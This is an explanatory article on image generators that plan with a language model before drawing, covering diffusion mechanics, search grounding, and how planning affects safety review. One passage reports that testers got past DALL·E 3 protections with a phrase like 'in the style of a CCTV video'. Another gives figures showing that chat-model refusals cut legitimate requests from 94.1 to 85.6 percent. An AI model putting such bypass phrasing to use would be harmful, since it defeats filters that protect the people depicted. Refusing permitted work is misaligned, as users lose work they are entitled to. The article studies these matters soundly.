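# Image generators that plan with a language model, and what this changes for safety review

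## How image generators worked before they planned

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a caption or a prompt. These programs came into wide use in 2022 with OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. A user typed a sentence and got a picture seconds later, with no intermediate step that a person could have read. Since late 2025, the leading products have started with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It reasons about the request, may search the web, and writes out what the image should contain. The language model in this role is called the planner, and the part of the system that then produces the picture is called the renderer. How much a planner adds for safety review depends on what reviewers could examine before, which depends on how the older generators made a picture.

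Image generators such as the first versions of Stable Diffusion learned to make pictures by cleaning up noise. They were often said to have "matched pixels to captions", but this is true of only one component. That component came from CLIP, a network OpenAI published in 2021 that scores how well a picture and a caption go together. Stable Diffusion borrowed the half of CLIP that handles text. The generator itself does no matching and has no library of pictures to search.

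### From noise to picture

Most older generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by an encoding of the caption. In 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel published the method that most later systems follow.

A text encoder first splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector for "bank" is different next to "river" than next to "loan", because the encoder mixes in information from neighbouring tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, the encoder takes about 75 tokens of the caption and cuts off the rest. It outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, which are the only information the rest of the system receives about the user's request.

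Engineers train the main network on a task that sounds unrelated to drawing. They take a picture from the training set, spoil it with a known amount of noise, and have the network estimate the noise. The spoiling follows a formula:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, written as one long list of numbers. The noise $\epsilon$ is a list of the same length, with each entry drawn at random from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The noise level $t$ is a whole number from 1 to a maximum $T$, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel set at 1,000. The engineers choose the values $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance so that they fall from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. So $x_1$ is almost the clean picture and $x_T$ is almost pure noise.

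The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average squared error of the network's estimate:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, takes as inputs the spoiled picture $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoded caption $c$. The double bars with the square denote the sum of the squared differences between each entry of the true noise and the network's estimate of it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over training pictures with their captions, random draws of noise, and noise levels.

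The model uses the caption only to help estimate the noise. Suppose noise almost completely hides a photograph of a red bus. A faint warm blotch in the middle could be nearly anything, but the caption "a red bus in the rain" makes it more likely to be a bus, and using that information reduces the model's error. Over hundreds of millions of examples, the model's weights come to reflect which words go with which arrangements of colour and shape, so it is partly right to describe the model as matching words to images.

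To make a new picture, the program starts with pure static that has no picture underneath. The network estimates the noise in it anyway, the program removes a part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner result goes back in. Later systems usually repeat this 20 to 50 times. Rearranging the spoiling formula gives, at any step, a current guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

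Early guesses are blurry because many pictures are compatible with so much noise, and the best estimate is roughly their average. All parts of the image therefore develop together, as davidyat.es' *Adventures in pixel space* (2025) describes, starting with vague shapes that fix the composition and then gaining finer detail. To save computing, Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, and a separate decoder then expands the result into 512 by 512 pixels.

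Left like this, the caption has too weak a pull, and pictures wander from the request. Ho and Salimans proposed the usual remedy, which they named classifier-free guidance. During training the engineers blank out the caption for a fraction of the examples, so that the same network also learns to estimate noise with no caption at all. At generation time the program runs the network twice per step, once with the caption and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

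$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the blank caption, $w$ is the guidance weight, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the guided estimate that the program uses. At $w=0$ the caption has no effect, and at $w=1$ the formula gives the ordinary estimate with the caption. Stable Diffusion users commonly leave $w$ at 7.5. At that weight, if the estimate for a spot is 0.20 without the caption and 0.24 with it, the guided estimate is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. Engineers could also use the formula as a crude safety measure by replacing the blank caption with the encoding of an unwanted word such as "nudity", which pushes the picture away from that word at every step.

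### One token at a time

An image can also come out piece by piece, the way a language model produces a sentence. A separate network, the tokenizer, divides a picture into patches and replaces each patch with an entry from a fixed list of patch types, so that the picture becomes a sequence of whole numbers. The generator then gives the sequence a probability, one token after another:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,c)$$

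Here $x$ is the whole sequence of $n$ image tokens, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $c$ is the caption, and $\prod$ means that the factors are multiplied together. Training raises this probability for real pictures with real captions. To generate an image, the program draws a first token at random according to the model's probabilities, then a second token given the first, and so on until the grid is full, usually going from the top left to the bottom right. A decoder then turns the grid into pixels. Unlike a diffusion model, which can revise any part of the picture until the last step, this program can't change a token once it is drawn, so later tokens have to fit around any mistake.

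In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, a safety document dated 25 March 2025, OpenAI described the fundamental difference between DALL·E and the new image generator in GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. DALL·E "operates as a diffusion model", while the new generator was autoregressive, meaning that it produced each token from the ones before. As davidyat.es points out, the first DALL·E, from 2021, was also autoregressive and used 1,024 image tokens from a list of 8,192, so the new method differed only from that of DALL·E 2 and 3.

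The larger novelty was that the image tokens now came from the same network that wrote ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* includes a sample picture of a whiteboard with a line about modeling text, pixels and sound together "with one big autoregressive transformer". A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models. Diffusion may still have done the final rendering. The blogger 10samarth takes another scribble on a whiteboard as a hint of this, because its arrows run from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels, but OpenAI publishes too little about its architectures to confirm it.

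The change of method alone made little difference to a safety reviewer, because a thousand whole numbers from a list of patch types are no easier to read than a partly denoised grid. But once text and image share one sequence, ordinary sentences can come before the image tokens, and the condition in the formula lets those sentences affect every token that follows.

### What the older checks had to go on

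Developers of the older generators could put a safeguard on the training data, on the prompt, or on the finished picture.

Developers filter the training data long before anyone types a request. Classifiers remove pornography, for example, from the collected pictures, in the hope that a network trained without it will be bad at producing it. The practice continues, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions safety classifiers that reduce the amount of harmful material in training, including sexual content involving minors. Because this filtering is based on the training pictures and not on any request, it works only for subjects that are objectionable in every context. It doesn't stop a generator that has learned from harmless photographs of a senator and of a prison cell from putting the senator in the cell.

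*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how narrow the protection inside the models was. Zhang and colleagues ran 6,432 prompts from 14 risk categories through eight openly available generators, made two pictures per prompt, and counted a prompt as a success if their detector flagged at least one. PixArt, a diffusion model, produced explicit pornography for 21 percent of the relevant prompts, compared with 98 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But PixArt's rate was 93 percent for weapons and conflict and 91 percent for bloody scenes. Filtering little besides nudity from the training data would produce roughly this pattern, though the ratios alone cannot show which measure was responsible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers attend to pornography first and neglect the rest.

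Averaged over the 14 categories, the eight generators produced risky pictures at rates from 77 percent (PixArt) to 92 percent (Stable Diffusion 3), and the more capable ones tended to do worse. The team had screened its prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and another generator, FLUX, and discarded those that failed to produce a risky picture, which biased the results against both models. HiDream, which was not used in the screening, still reached 90 percent. The team also tested nine methods of making a generator safer by changing its guidance, editing its weights or training it further, and found that they had limited success in suppressing several kinds of harmful content at once.

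A prompt filter checks only the user's words. The simplest kind is a blacklist, which compares the prompt with a dictionary of forbidden terms and misses any harmful request that avoids them. A more flexible kind is a classifier that judges the encoded prompt as a whole, but Zhang and colleagues note that such classifiers depend on large fixed training sets and generalise poorly to content outside them. Neither kind has any information about the picture the generator will make. In OpenAI's 2023 tests of DALL·E 3, a request for "a famous pop star", which names nobody, could produce a recognisable face, according to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*. Testers also found that a phrase such as "in the style of a CCTV video" could get requests past the protections.

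A classifier that checks the finished picture receives the pixels, so clever wording in the prompt cannot hide a wound or a weapon from it. But it does not receive the request, and the same photorealistic picture of a man at a lectern could be a portrait the sitter ordered, a joke or a forgery. Most image filters of the period only labelled a picture risky or not risky. Zhang and colleagues found that existing detectors could not handle all 14 of their categories, so they built their own from a small multimodal model (a language model that also takes pictures as input). Their detector receives each picture with a written description of the risky element to look for, and it reached 91.8 percent accuracy. Much of that accuracy presumably comes from the descriptions. People had prepared them by looking at earlier pictures from the same prompts, and a live service in 2023 had nobody to do this.

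Safety checks had no readable text to examine between the prompt and the finished picture. The caption vectors and noise estimates were numbers with no individual meaning. An engineer could stop a diffusion model halfway and look at the intermediate picture, but it was blurred and gave a classifier less information than the sharp version produced seconds later. During these steps, the model filled in whatever the caption left open, such as the face of "a doctor" or the lettering on a placard, without leaving a written record.

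In 2025, OpenAI measured one such unstated detail, gender. When a prompt described a single person without giving a gender, DALL·E 3 produced a man 86 percent of the time and GPT-4o 79 percent. There is no reason for a prompt filter to block the word "doctor" or for an output classifier to block a picture of a male doctor, because the skew appears only across many pictures. Part of the skew in DALL·E 3 may have come from a caption that the user did not write.

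### From caption rewriting to planning, 2023 to 2026

DALL·E 3 arrived in October 2023. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a system that was trained on captioned pictures and generates a new image from a text prompt. OpenAI said it was adding this system to ChatGPT as a component. The integration changed how people used DALL·E 3. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) remarked that nobody prompted it directly, because users wrote to ChatGPT, which then wrote the caption.

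The rewriting also served as a safeguard, because ChatGPT could leave out a name or decline to pass the request on. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI tested 500 prompts that sought pictures of famous people without naming them, ChatGPT rejected 33.8 percent and the output classifier rejected another 29.0 percent, or about 44 percent of those ChatGPT had let through. Only 0.7 percent produced a picture of a public figure. So two years before the first planners, a language model already handled requests before they reached the generator, and it produced text that a filter could check. That text was only a caption, and the model did no research and wrote out no reasoning about what the picture should show.

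GPT-4o's image generation followed on 25 March 2025, and Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* reports that the same technology reached outside developers in April as gpt-image-1. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o's image generation shows that a language model that could only pass on or refuse a request added a little safety, but under attack it also blocked many legitimate requests. In conversations written by hired attackers, blocking at the prompt and at the output kept 95.5 percent free of pictures that broke the rules. When the chat model could also refuse, that figure rose to 97.1 percent, while the share of legitimate requests that went through fell from 94.1 to 85.6 percent. On prompts meant to resemble real use, both figures moved by only 0.3 percentage points.

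In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro Image, marketed as Nano Banana Pro. It reasons about a request before generating an image and can search the web while doing so, a core capability that OpenAI's later Images 2.0 shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. OpenAI's first release after Google's was the more modest GPT Image 1.5, on 16 December. It offered more precise edits and up to four times the speed, according to OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025).

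OpenAI added planning to ChatGPT's image generation on 21 April 2026 with Images 2.0. The release's *System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode, which adds reasoning, tools and live web search to image generation, and an instant mode without them. The card does not indicate whether the renderer uses diffusion, image tokens or a mixture.

OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026, with better editing and waiting times cut by up to half. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported a volume of more than 3 billion images a week. By the release of Images 2.6 in early November, the volume was 4 billion a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). The main new feature of Images 2.6 was animation, but it also gave developers a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it. The low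 setting is for quick edits, and medium or high is for pictures with many elements or constraints.

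## What the language model does before the image is drawn

A planner turns a short request into a description detailed enough to draw from. Developers don't publish the exact sequence of steps, but their documentation and a few open research models show most of them. The planner interprets the request, infers missing details, chooses the content and layout, and writes a final description, which the renderer turns into a picture. Some systems then check the picture and revise it. Several of these steps can happen in a single passage of text.

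A convenient test is the request "a calendar page for the month of the next leap day", typed in December 2026. The correct page shows February 2028, which has 29 days and starts on a Tuesday, but the request includes none of these details.

### From eleven words to a calendar page

The planner usually receives more than the eleven words. Its input can include the earlier conversation, uploaded pictures, the developer's standing instructions and today's date. It first interprets the request as asking for a single page in the style of a printed calendar, for a month it still has to identify. In a chat, the user may want either a new picture or a change to the last one. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, describes an "action" setting that by default leaves this choice to the language model.

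The planner then works out the missing facts. Every fourth year in this century is a leap year, so the next one after 2026 is 2028. The planner also needs the weekday on which February 2028 starts. 1 December 2026 is a Tuesday, and 1 February 2028 is 31 + 365 + 31 = 427 days later. That is exactly 61 weeks, so 1 February 2028 is also a Tuesday. The calculation depends on today's date, so a language model whose training data end in 2023, and which receives no date, could easily choose February 2024. That month also has 29 days, but it starts on a Thursday, and the resulting page would still look plausible.

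The older kind of generator has no step for this calculation, so it fills a grid with numerals like those that appear with the words "leap day" in its training images.

Filling other gaps requires general knowledge. One sample request in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* is for a realistic crowd scene in Bethel, New York, on 16 August 1969. The request doesn't mention the Woodstock festival, which was under way there that day, so the model has to supply the stage, the clothes and the size of the crowd from what it learned in training. The guide tells developers to check such details for historical accuracy. Some planners can search the web for facts the model has not learned.

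Once the facts are settled, the planner decides the layout. If the week starts on Monday, the 1st goes in the second column, and the month fills five rows with one blank cell at the beginning and five at the end. If it starts on Sunday, the 1st goes in the third column. The request doesn't specify the first day of the week, so the planner has to choose, perhaps based on the user's language or country. It also chooses a typeface, a background and whether to mark the 29th.

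The text that the planner writes while working all this out is the reasoning trace. It may contain the arithmetic and rejected options such as 2024. The refined prompt is the final description, with only the results. For the calendar it could read:

> A printed calendar page is headed "February 2028" and has seven columns labelled Monday to Sunday and five rows of cells. The first row has a blank cell under Monday, then 1 to 6. The next three rows are filled with 7 to 27. The last row has 28 under Monday and 29 under Tuesday, then five blank cells. A red circle surrounds 29. The numerals are plain black on white paper, and there is no other text.

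A rewritten prompt can add content as well as clear up an ambiguity. In an example from OpenAI, the user asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear who is wearing the scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter, but it also describes both animals as "cute and friendly", which the user did not ask for.

The renderer receives the refined prompt, any reference pictures, and settings such as the picture's size, and returns pixels. It can make mistakes even if every number in the plan is right. For example, it might draw 19 twice or shift the last row one column to the right.

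A model that accepts pictures as input can catch such a mistake by comparing the page with the refined prompt. It either approves the page or writes a correction, such as "29 is under Wednesday, move it one column to the left". If there is a correction, the renderer edits the page or draws it again. There is little public documentation of automatic checks like this. OpenAI's guides mostly leave the inspection to the developer, who can ask for one change at a time.

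### Drafts, series and animations

Google's image models can produce drafts, known as thought images, before the final picture. CometAPI, which sells access to other companies' models, warns its users that Gemini's responses may include these intermediate pictures, marked as thoughts. MindStudio's *What is Gemini 3 Pro Image*, a vendor's blog post, says the model makes up to two of them to refine composition and logic. On the calendar page, the model could correct a first draft that had the 29th in the wrong column before the user saw anything.

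Developers can ask to see the model's thoughts. A post on Google's developer forum, *Unable to check thoughts with gemini-3-pro-image-preview*, reproduces sample code that requests them and displays their text. According to the post, the thoughts did not appear when the request was for images only, so access seems to depend on the settings.

OpenAI's "partial images" are previews of a single picture as it is being generated, like the blurred stages of a diffusion model. A developer can request up to three, and each uses 100 extra image tokens. Nothing in OpenAI's guide suggests that the model examines these previews and changes its plan.

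Planning also makes it easier to get several matching pictures from one request. If a user wants calendar pages for January, February and March 2028, the planner can describe the typeface, colours and border once, repeat that description for every page, and separately work out that the months start on a Saturday, a Tuesday and a Wednesday. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode*, an article on the minor news site Index.vn, reports that the model can produce up to eight images from a single prompt. OpenAI's developer documentation does not explain how the model keeps such a set consistent.

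Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, a guide named after the nickname of Gemini's image models, describes a looser kind of series. It includes a sample request for an illustrated story about the life cycle of a monarch butterfly, and the response alternates between text and pictures. If the model generates the text and pictures as one sequence, the fourth picture can depend on the first three as well as on the text.

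OpenAI's Images 2.6 draws the frames of a GIF together in a single large picture divided into cells, which Mediasat calls a sprite sheet. Drawing them together makes a character less likely to change from one frame to the next. Developers can ask for 2 to 16 frames, and the default is nine frames, each lasting a fifth of a second.

### One network or two

There are two ways to connect a planner to a renderer. In the first, the planner is a language model that hands a text to a separate image model. Write $r$ for the request, $z$ for the reasoning trace, $y$ for the refined prompt and $x$ for the picture. The system then works in two stages:

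$$y\sim p_\theta(y\mid r,z),\qquad x\sim p_\phi(x\mid y)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random according to", and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of two different networks. The words of the request influence the picture only through $y$. If the planner leaves the instruction to circle the 29th out of $y$, the renderer never receives it.

In the second design, a unified multimodal model, one network writes the text and then draws within the same context:

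$$x\sim p_\theta(x\mid r,z,y)$$

Here the picture can depend on the original request and the whole reasoning trace, including the rejected options. The image generator can still use details from the request that the refined prompt leaves out. The drawback for a reviewer is that the refined prompt is no longer the only text that shapes the picture.

OpenAI documents the first design for one of its programming interfaces, the Responses API. The developer names a general language model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and an image model, such as GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. The language model rewrites the prompt and calls the image model as a tool. The developer can read the rewritten prompt in the "revised_prompt" field. OpenAI's other interface, the Image API, sends the developer's prompt directly to the image model.

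But OpenAI's image model also does some planning, which the complexity setting of Images 2.6 adjusts. A request through the Responses API can therefore go through two rounds of planning, and the revised prompt records only the first. The second has no equivalent record. OpenAI notes that GPT-Image-2.6 does not support "reasoning.summary", the setting that returns a summary of the reasoning on OpenAI's language models.

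OpenAI does not disclose what this inner planning consists of, or whether it takes the form of sentences. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), the company described Images 2.0 only as a "generalist model" or "GPT for images" and declined to name the architecture. One test in the safety document for Images 2.5 shows that the image model can handle a good deal of text without a separate planner. OpenAI instructed the model to draw a picture containing a visible scratchpad of reasoning and a final answer to a technical question, then graded the answer. The test doesn't show how the model plans an ordinary picture.

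Google's documentation suggests that Gemini 3 Pro Image uses the unified design. Fortin and Raisinghani's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* describes it as built on Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* lists text and images as both inputs and outputs of the model. Text and images also share a limit of 32,768 output tokens, and an image of about one megapixel uses 1,120 of them.

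A picture with four times as many pixels also counts as 1,120 tokens, and one with sixteen times as many counts as 2,000. If the network really produces these tokens, another component must add the fine detail of the larger pictures. The tokens could also be just a billing unit, so these figures don't establish how the system works internally. Google documents a single product that writes and draws, but it is only a reasonable inference that a single network does both.

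Research models are easier to examine because their developers publish the design. BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, has one set of weights for understanding and text and another for drawing, and both operate on the same sequence. It draws with a method closely related to diffusion, which shows that a unified model does not have to generate images one token at a time.

In *ReasonUni*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a unified network, which produces text and image tokens in the same way, on editing tasks. The network receives a picture and an instruction, such as placing a fizzy tablet in a glass of water, and writes a description of the scene after the edit, with the tablet dissolving and the water turning hazy. It then draws the new picture from that description alone, so the description has to mention whatever should stay the same as well as what should change. Even a unified network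 can therefore be made to draw only from readable text.

The shared network also lets engineers use the finished pictures to improve the planning. When a picture comes out wrong, the fault may lie in the description or in the drawing, and Wu and colleagues separate the two by sampling. For each task the network writes $K$ descriptions and draws $M$ pictures from each. Every picture receives a reward $R_{k,j}$, which measures how similar it is to the correct result, where $k$ numbers the description and $j$ the picture. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the training signals are:

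$$S_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}R_{k,j},\qquad A_k=\frac{S_k-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad A_{k,j}=\frac{R_{k,j}-S_k}{\sigma_k}$$

$S_k$ is the average reward of the pictures from description $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the averages $S_k$ over all $K$ descriptions. Training makes a description more likely if its $A_k$ is positive and a picture more likely if its $A_{k,j}$ is positive. Suppose one description leads to pictures with rewards 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and another to pictures with rewards 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The averages are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second description counts as the worse plan. Its third picture still receives a positive signal, because its reward of 0.9 is above that description's average.

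### The complexity setting

Both companies let developers choose how much planning an image model does. OpenAI calls the setting complexity, and Google calls it the thinking level.

| Model | Default level | Other levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.6 (Sunburst and Flare) | high | low, medium |
| Gemini Nano Banana 2.1 | medium | minimal, high |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and its Lite version | minimal | high |

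GPT-Image-2.6 does the most planning it can unless the developer sets a lower complexity in the request. A separate quality setting controls how finely the model renders texture and small lettering. Complexity is the setting to change if the numbers on a calendar page are in the wrong columns, and quality is the one to change if they are in the right columns but hard to read.

OpenAI illustrates the levels with a request for a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. The request doesn't specify the design of the trophy, the uniforms or any lettering. At low complexity, the trophy has a crown. At medium complexity, it has a laurel wreath, and the shirts have crests. Both versions show a large "CHAMPIONS" banner in front of the team. At high complexity, the banner is back in the stands, and the players are in the foreground.

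OpenAI made only one picture per level, so the high version's seemingly better composition could be due to chance. Two pictures from the same prompt at the same level can also differ in such details, because each starts from different random numbers. A fair test would need many pictures per level. OpenAI similarly advises developers who run their own comparisons to repeat each request and count how often the result meets their criteria.

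More planning doesn't always improve the image. OpenAI says that higher complexity may make little visible difference when a prompt already fixes the layout, text and style. For a small edit, such as recolouring one vase in a photograph of a kitchen, it recommends starting at low complexity, because higher complexity can introduce unwanted changes.

### Does writing the plan down improve the picture?

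Measuring the effect of a written plan requires a model that can draw both with and without one. Comparing products isn't enough, because an image generator with a planner usually differs from its predecessor in many other ways. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng et al., 2025) reports such a test on BAGEL, using the same weights and prompts in two runs. In one run, the model drew directly from the prompt. In the other, it first wrote out its reasoning and then drew with that text in its context.

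The prompts came from WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 requests that describe their subject indirectly. One of them asks for Einstein's favourite musical instrument, so the picture should show a violin. A language model, GPT-4o, grades each picture from 0 to 2 on three points, and the benchmark combines the grades:

$$\text{WiScore}=\frac{0.7\,C+0.2\,R+0.1\,A}{2}$$

$C$ is consistency with the intended meaning, $R$ is realism and $A$ is aesthetic quality. The score runs from 0 to 1. A beautiful, realistic picture of a piano would get 0 for consistency and at most 0.3 overall.

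BAGEL scored 0.52 without written reasoning and 0.70 with it. GPT-4o's image generation scored 0.80 in the same comparison. BAGEL's improvement varied widely by subject. Its score rose from 0.44 to 0.76 on cultural knowledge and from 0.39 to 0.58 on chemistry, but only from 0.68 to 0.75 on spatial questions. This fits the idea that the model already had much of the knowledge but could not use it well while drawing, and that naming the object in text first, such as "violin", left it with an ordinary drawing task.

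Every request in WISE requires some reasoning, so the gain would presumably be much smaller on a request like "a red bus in the rain". The judge is also a language model and can misread a picture. The second run used more computation and gave the renderer a longer description, so some of the gain may have come from these rather than from reasoning. That distinction hardly matters for a request like the leap-day calendar, because a longer description helps only if it contains the right month.

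Wu and colleagues also report gains on WISE, but theirs come from additional training. Their method raised one version of their base network from 0.24 to 0.37. An earlier method without the reasoning element reached only 0.26 with the same training data, so the data alone do not explain the gain. A stronger version, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, rose only from 0.45 to 0.48.

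### What planning costs and what still fails

Planning adds a noticeable delay. OpenAI warns that complex prompts may take up to two minutes. Mediasat reports that Flare, the smaller GPT-Image-2.6 model, can return a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. Model size and rendering quality account for part of this difference, and OpenAI does not publish how much of the wait is planning.

Planning seems cheap compared with drawing. OpenAI charges 30 dollars per million image output tokens, so a picture of 824 tokens costs about 2.5 cents, with no separate fee for higher complexity. In its Responses API, the developer also pays for the tokens of the language model that rewrites the prompt. Google bills for thinking tokens whether or not the developer views them.

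During the preview period, Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* listed prices of 13.4 cents for a picture from Gemini 3 Pro Image and 12 dollars per million output tokens for the text model Gemini 3.1 Pro. As a rough estimate, a reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens at that text rate would add 1.2 cents, or about 9 percent of the price of the picture. Drafts could add more, depending on how Google charges for them.

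The remaining weaknesses OpenAI lists for its image models are relevant to the calendar page. The models can still place text imprecisely or render it unclearly, and they can misplace elements in structured layouts, so the renderer may put a date in the wrong place even if the planner got every date right. They can also draw a recurring character or brand element inconsistently from one picture to the next.

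The system sometimes adds details that were not in the prompt. OpenAI's prompting guide includes a sample slide with invented market figures and tells developers to check each number, along with "any extra percentage the model adds". When part of a photograph must stay identical pixel for pixel, the guide recommends pasting the edited area into the original so that the model cannot change the rest of the picture.

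Published scores for research models are lower still. GenEval++ tests models on prompts that combine requirements such as colour, number and position. Wu and colleagues' training raised the score of the better of their two networks from 40 to 46.8 out of 100. Commercial models probably do much better, but neither OpenAI nor Google says in its developer guides how often a picture departs from its plan.

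## How web search feeds an image, and how it can mislead

A planner can't work out the appearance of the 2025 Osaka Expo mascot the way it can work out the leap-day calendar, from today's date and some arithmetic. If neither the planner nor the renderer learned what the mascot looks like in training, the system has to look it up or invent it. A renderer on its own will invent it, because it is trained to produce a picture for every prompt. The usual remedy is search grounding, which means basing an image on text or pictures retrieved from the web during the request.

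*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,840 prompts from a commercial image platform. It also compiled a list of 31,537 characters, people, objects and symbols from such prompts, and 93.1 percent of these appeared in only one prompt. A larger training set would cover more of them, but it couldn't cover any that emerged after training ended.

### From a missing fact to a reference picture

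In Wang and colleagues' system, the planner, a language model, first lists the gaps in a request and rates how serious each one is. The system searches only for gaps rated critical or important, and makes at most three queries per request. The kind of search depends on the gap. A timeline of Chinese dynasties needs names and dates from a text search, while a game character's costume needs a picture from an image search, because a description leaves too many details unspecified. The Expo mascot needs both kinds of search.

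The planner then writes its queries, and for anything new it helps to search for text before images. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a redesigned soft-drink bottle. The paper's planner, Ranger-8B, first finds the official announcement, which says that the new bottle has a black cap and an updated label, and then searches for pictures. Ranger's first image search had a correct picture among the top four results for 71.7 percent of prompts. An untrained version of the same language model, which went straight to image search, did so for 54.4 percent. Ranger's training may account for part of that difference.

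Next the planner chooses among the results. Ranger compares each picture, its title and its source page with the facts it has gathered, and rejects older versions and sister products. It also checks whether several candidates show the same thing. If the best picture shows the bottle alongside cans, Ranger crops it to the bottle, since a renderer tends to reproduce everything in a reference image.

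Finally, the planner writes the refined prompt and attaches the pictures. In the notation used earlier for a separate planner and renderer, the system now works like this:

$$(y,v)\sim p_\theta(y,v\mid r,z,d),\qquad x\sim p_\phi(x\mid y,v)$$

As before, $r$ is the request, $z$ the reasoning trace, $y$ the refined prompt and $x$ the finished picture. In addition, $d$ is everything the search returned, and $v$ is the set of reference pictures the planner kept. The renderer receives $v$ directly. The refined prompt may say only that a figure wears the coat from the first reference image, so someone who reads only the prompt can't tell what the coat looks like. Retrieved pictures therefore need their own safety checks.

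### Gen-Searcher: training a planner to search

In *Gen-Searcher*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open planner for this job and published its instructions. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a language model that accepts pictures and has about 8 billion weights, and left the renderer unchanged. The planner has three tools. One searches for web pages, one searches for images, and the third opens a page and returns a summary written by another language model.

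The planner may make up to eight tool calls per request, one at a time, and must search for images at least once. It normally keeps one picture per image search and passes on no more than five. Each picture comes with a note on what to copy from it, such as a jacket or a stadium roof.

Feng and colleagues had no existing examples of good searches, so they used other models to produce them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote prompts in about 20 categories, from chemistry to celebrities, that should take several searches to answer. It then carried out the searches and wrote refined prompts, and Nano Banana Pro drew the pictures. Another model, Seed1.8, scored the results for correctness, safety and other qualities. The team kept about 17,000 of roughly 30,000 examples. They used 10,000 to teach the planner by imitation and 6,000 for reinforcement learning, in which the planner tries its own searches and receives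 a reward. People checked another 630, which became a benchmark called KnowGen.

The reward has two parts, because a good search can still end in a bad picture:

$$R=(1-\alpha)R_{\text{image}}+\alpha R_{\text{text}},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

$R_{\text{text}}$ measures whether the refined prompt and the chosen references contain what a perfect renderer would need. $R_{\text{image}}$ is the K-Score of the finished picture, which is also the benchmark's measure:

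$$\text{K-Score}=0.1\,F+0.4\,V+0.4\,T+0.1\,A$$

$F$ is faithfulness to the requested scene, $V$ is the visual correctness of the subject, $T$ is the accuracy of any required lettering, and $A$ is aesthetic quality. GPT-4.1 grades each as 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the planner finds everything it needs, so $R_{\text{text}}=1$, but the renderer garbles the lettering. With $F=1$, $V=0.5$, $T=0$ and $A=0.5$, the K-Score is 0.35 and the reward is 0.675. If a careless search with $R_{\text{text}}=0.25$ led to an equally poor picture, the reward would be 0.30. A reward based on the picture alone would be the same for both searches.

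On KnowGen, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the planner improved all three renderers that the team tried:

| Renderer | On its own | With Gen-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 14.98 | 31.52 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 31.01 | 47.29 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 50.38 | 53.30 |

The planner had trained only with Qwen's renderer, so the gain on Seedream shows that what it learned carries over to another renderer. Nano Banana Pro gained little overall, but its visual correctness on popular culture and news rose from 30.5 to 43.0, while its text accuracy hardly changed. Feng and colleagues suggest that Nano Banana Pro already searched for text but not for pictures. Its aesthetic scores fell by 4 to 6 points, perhaps because several references are hard to combine gracefully.

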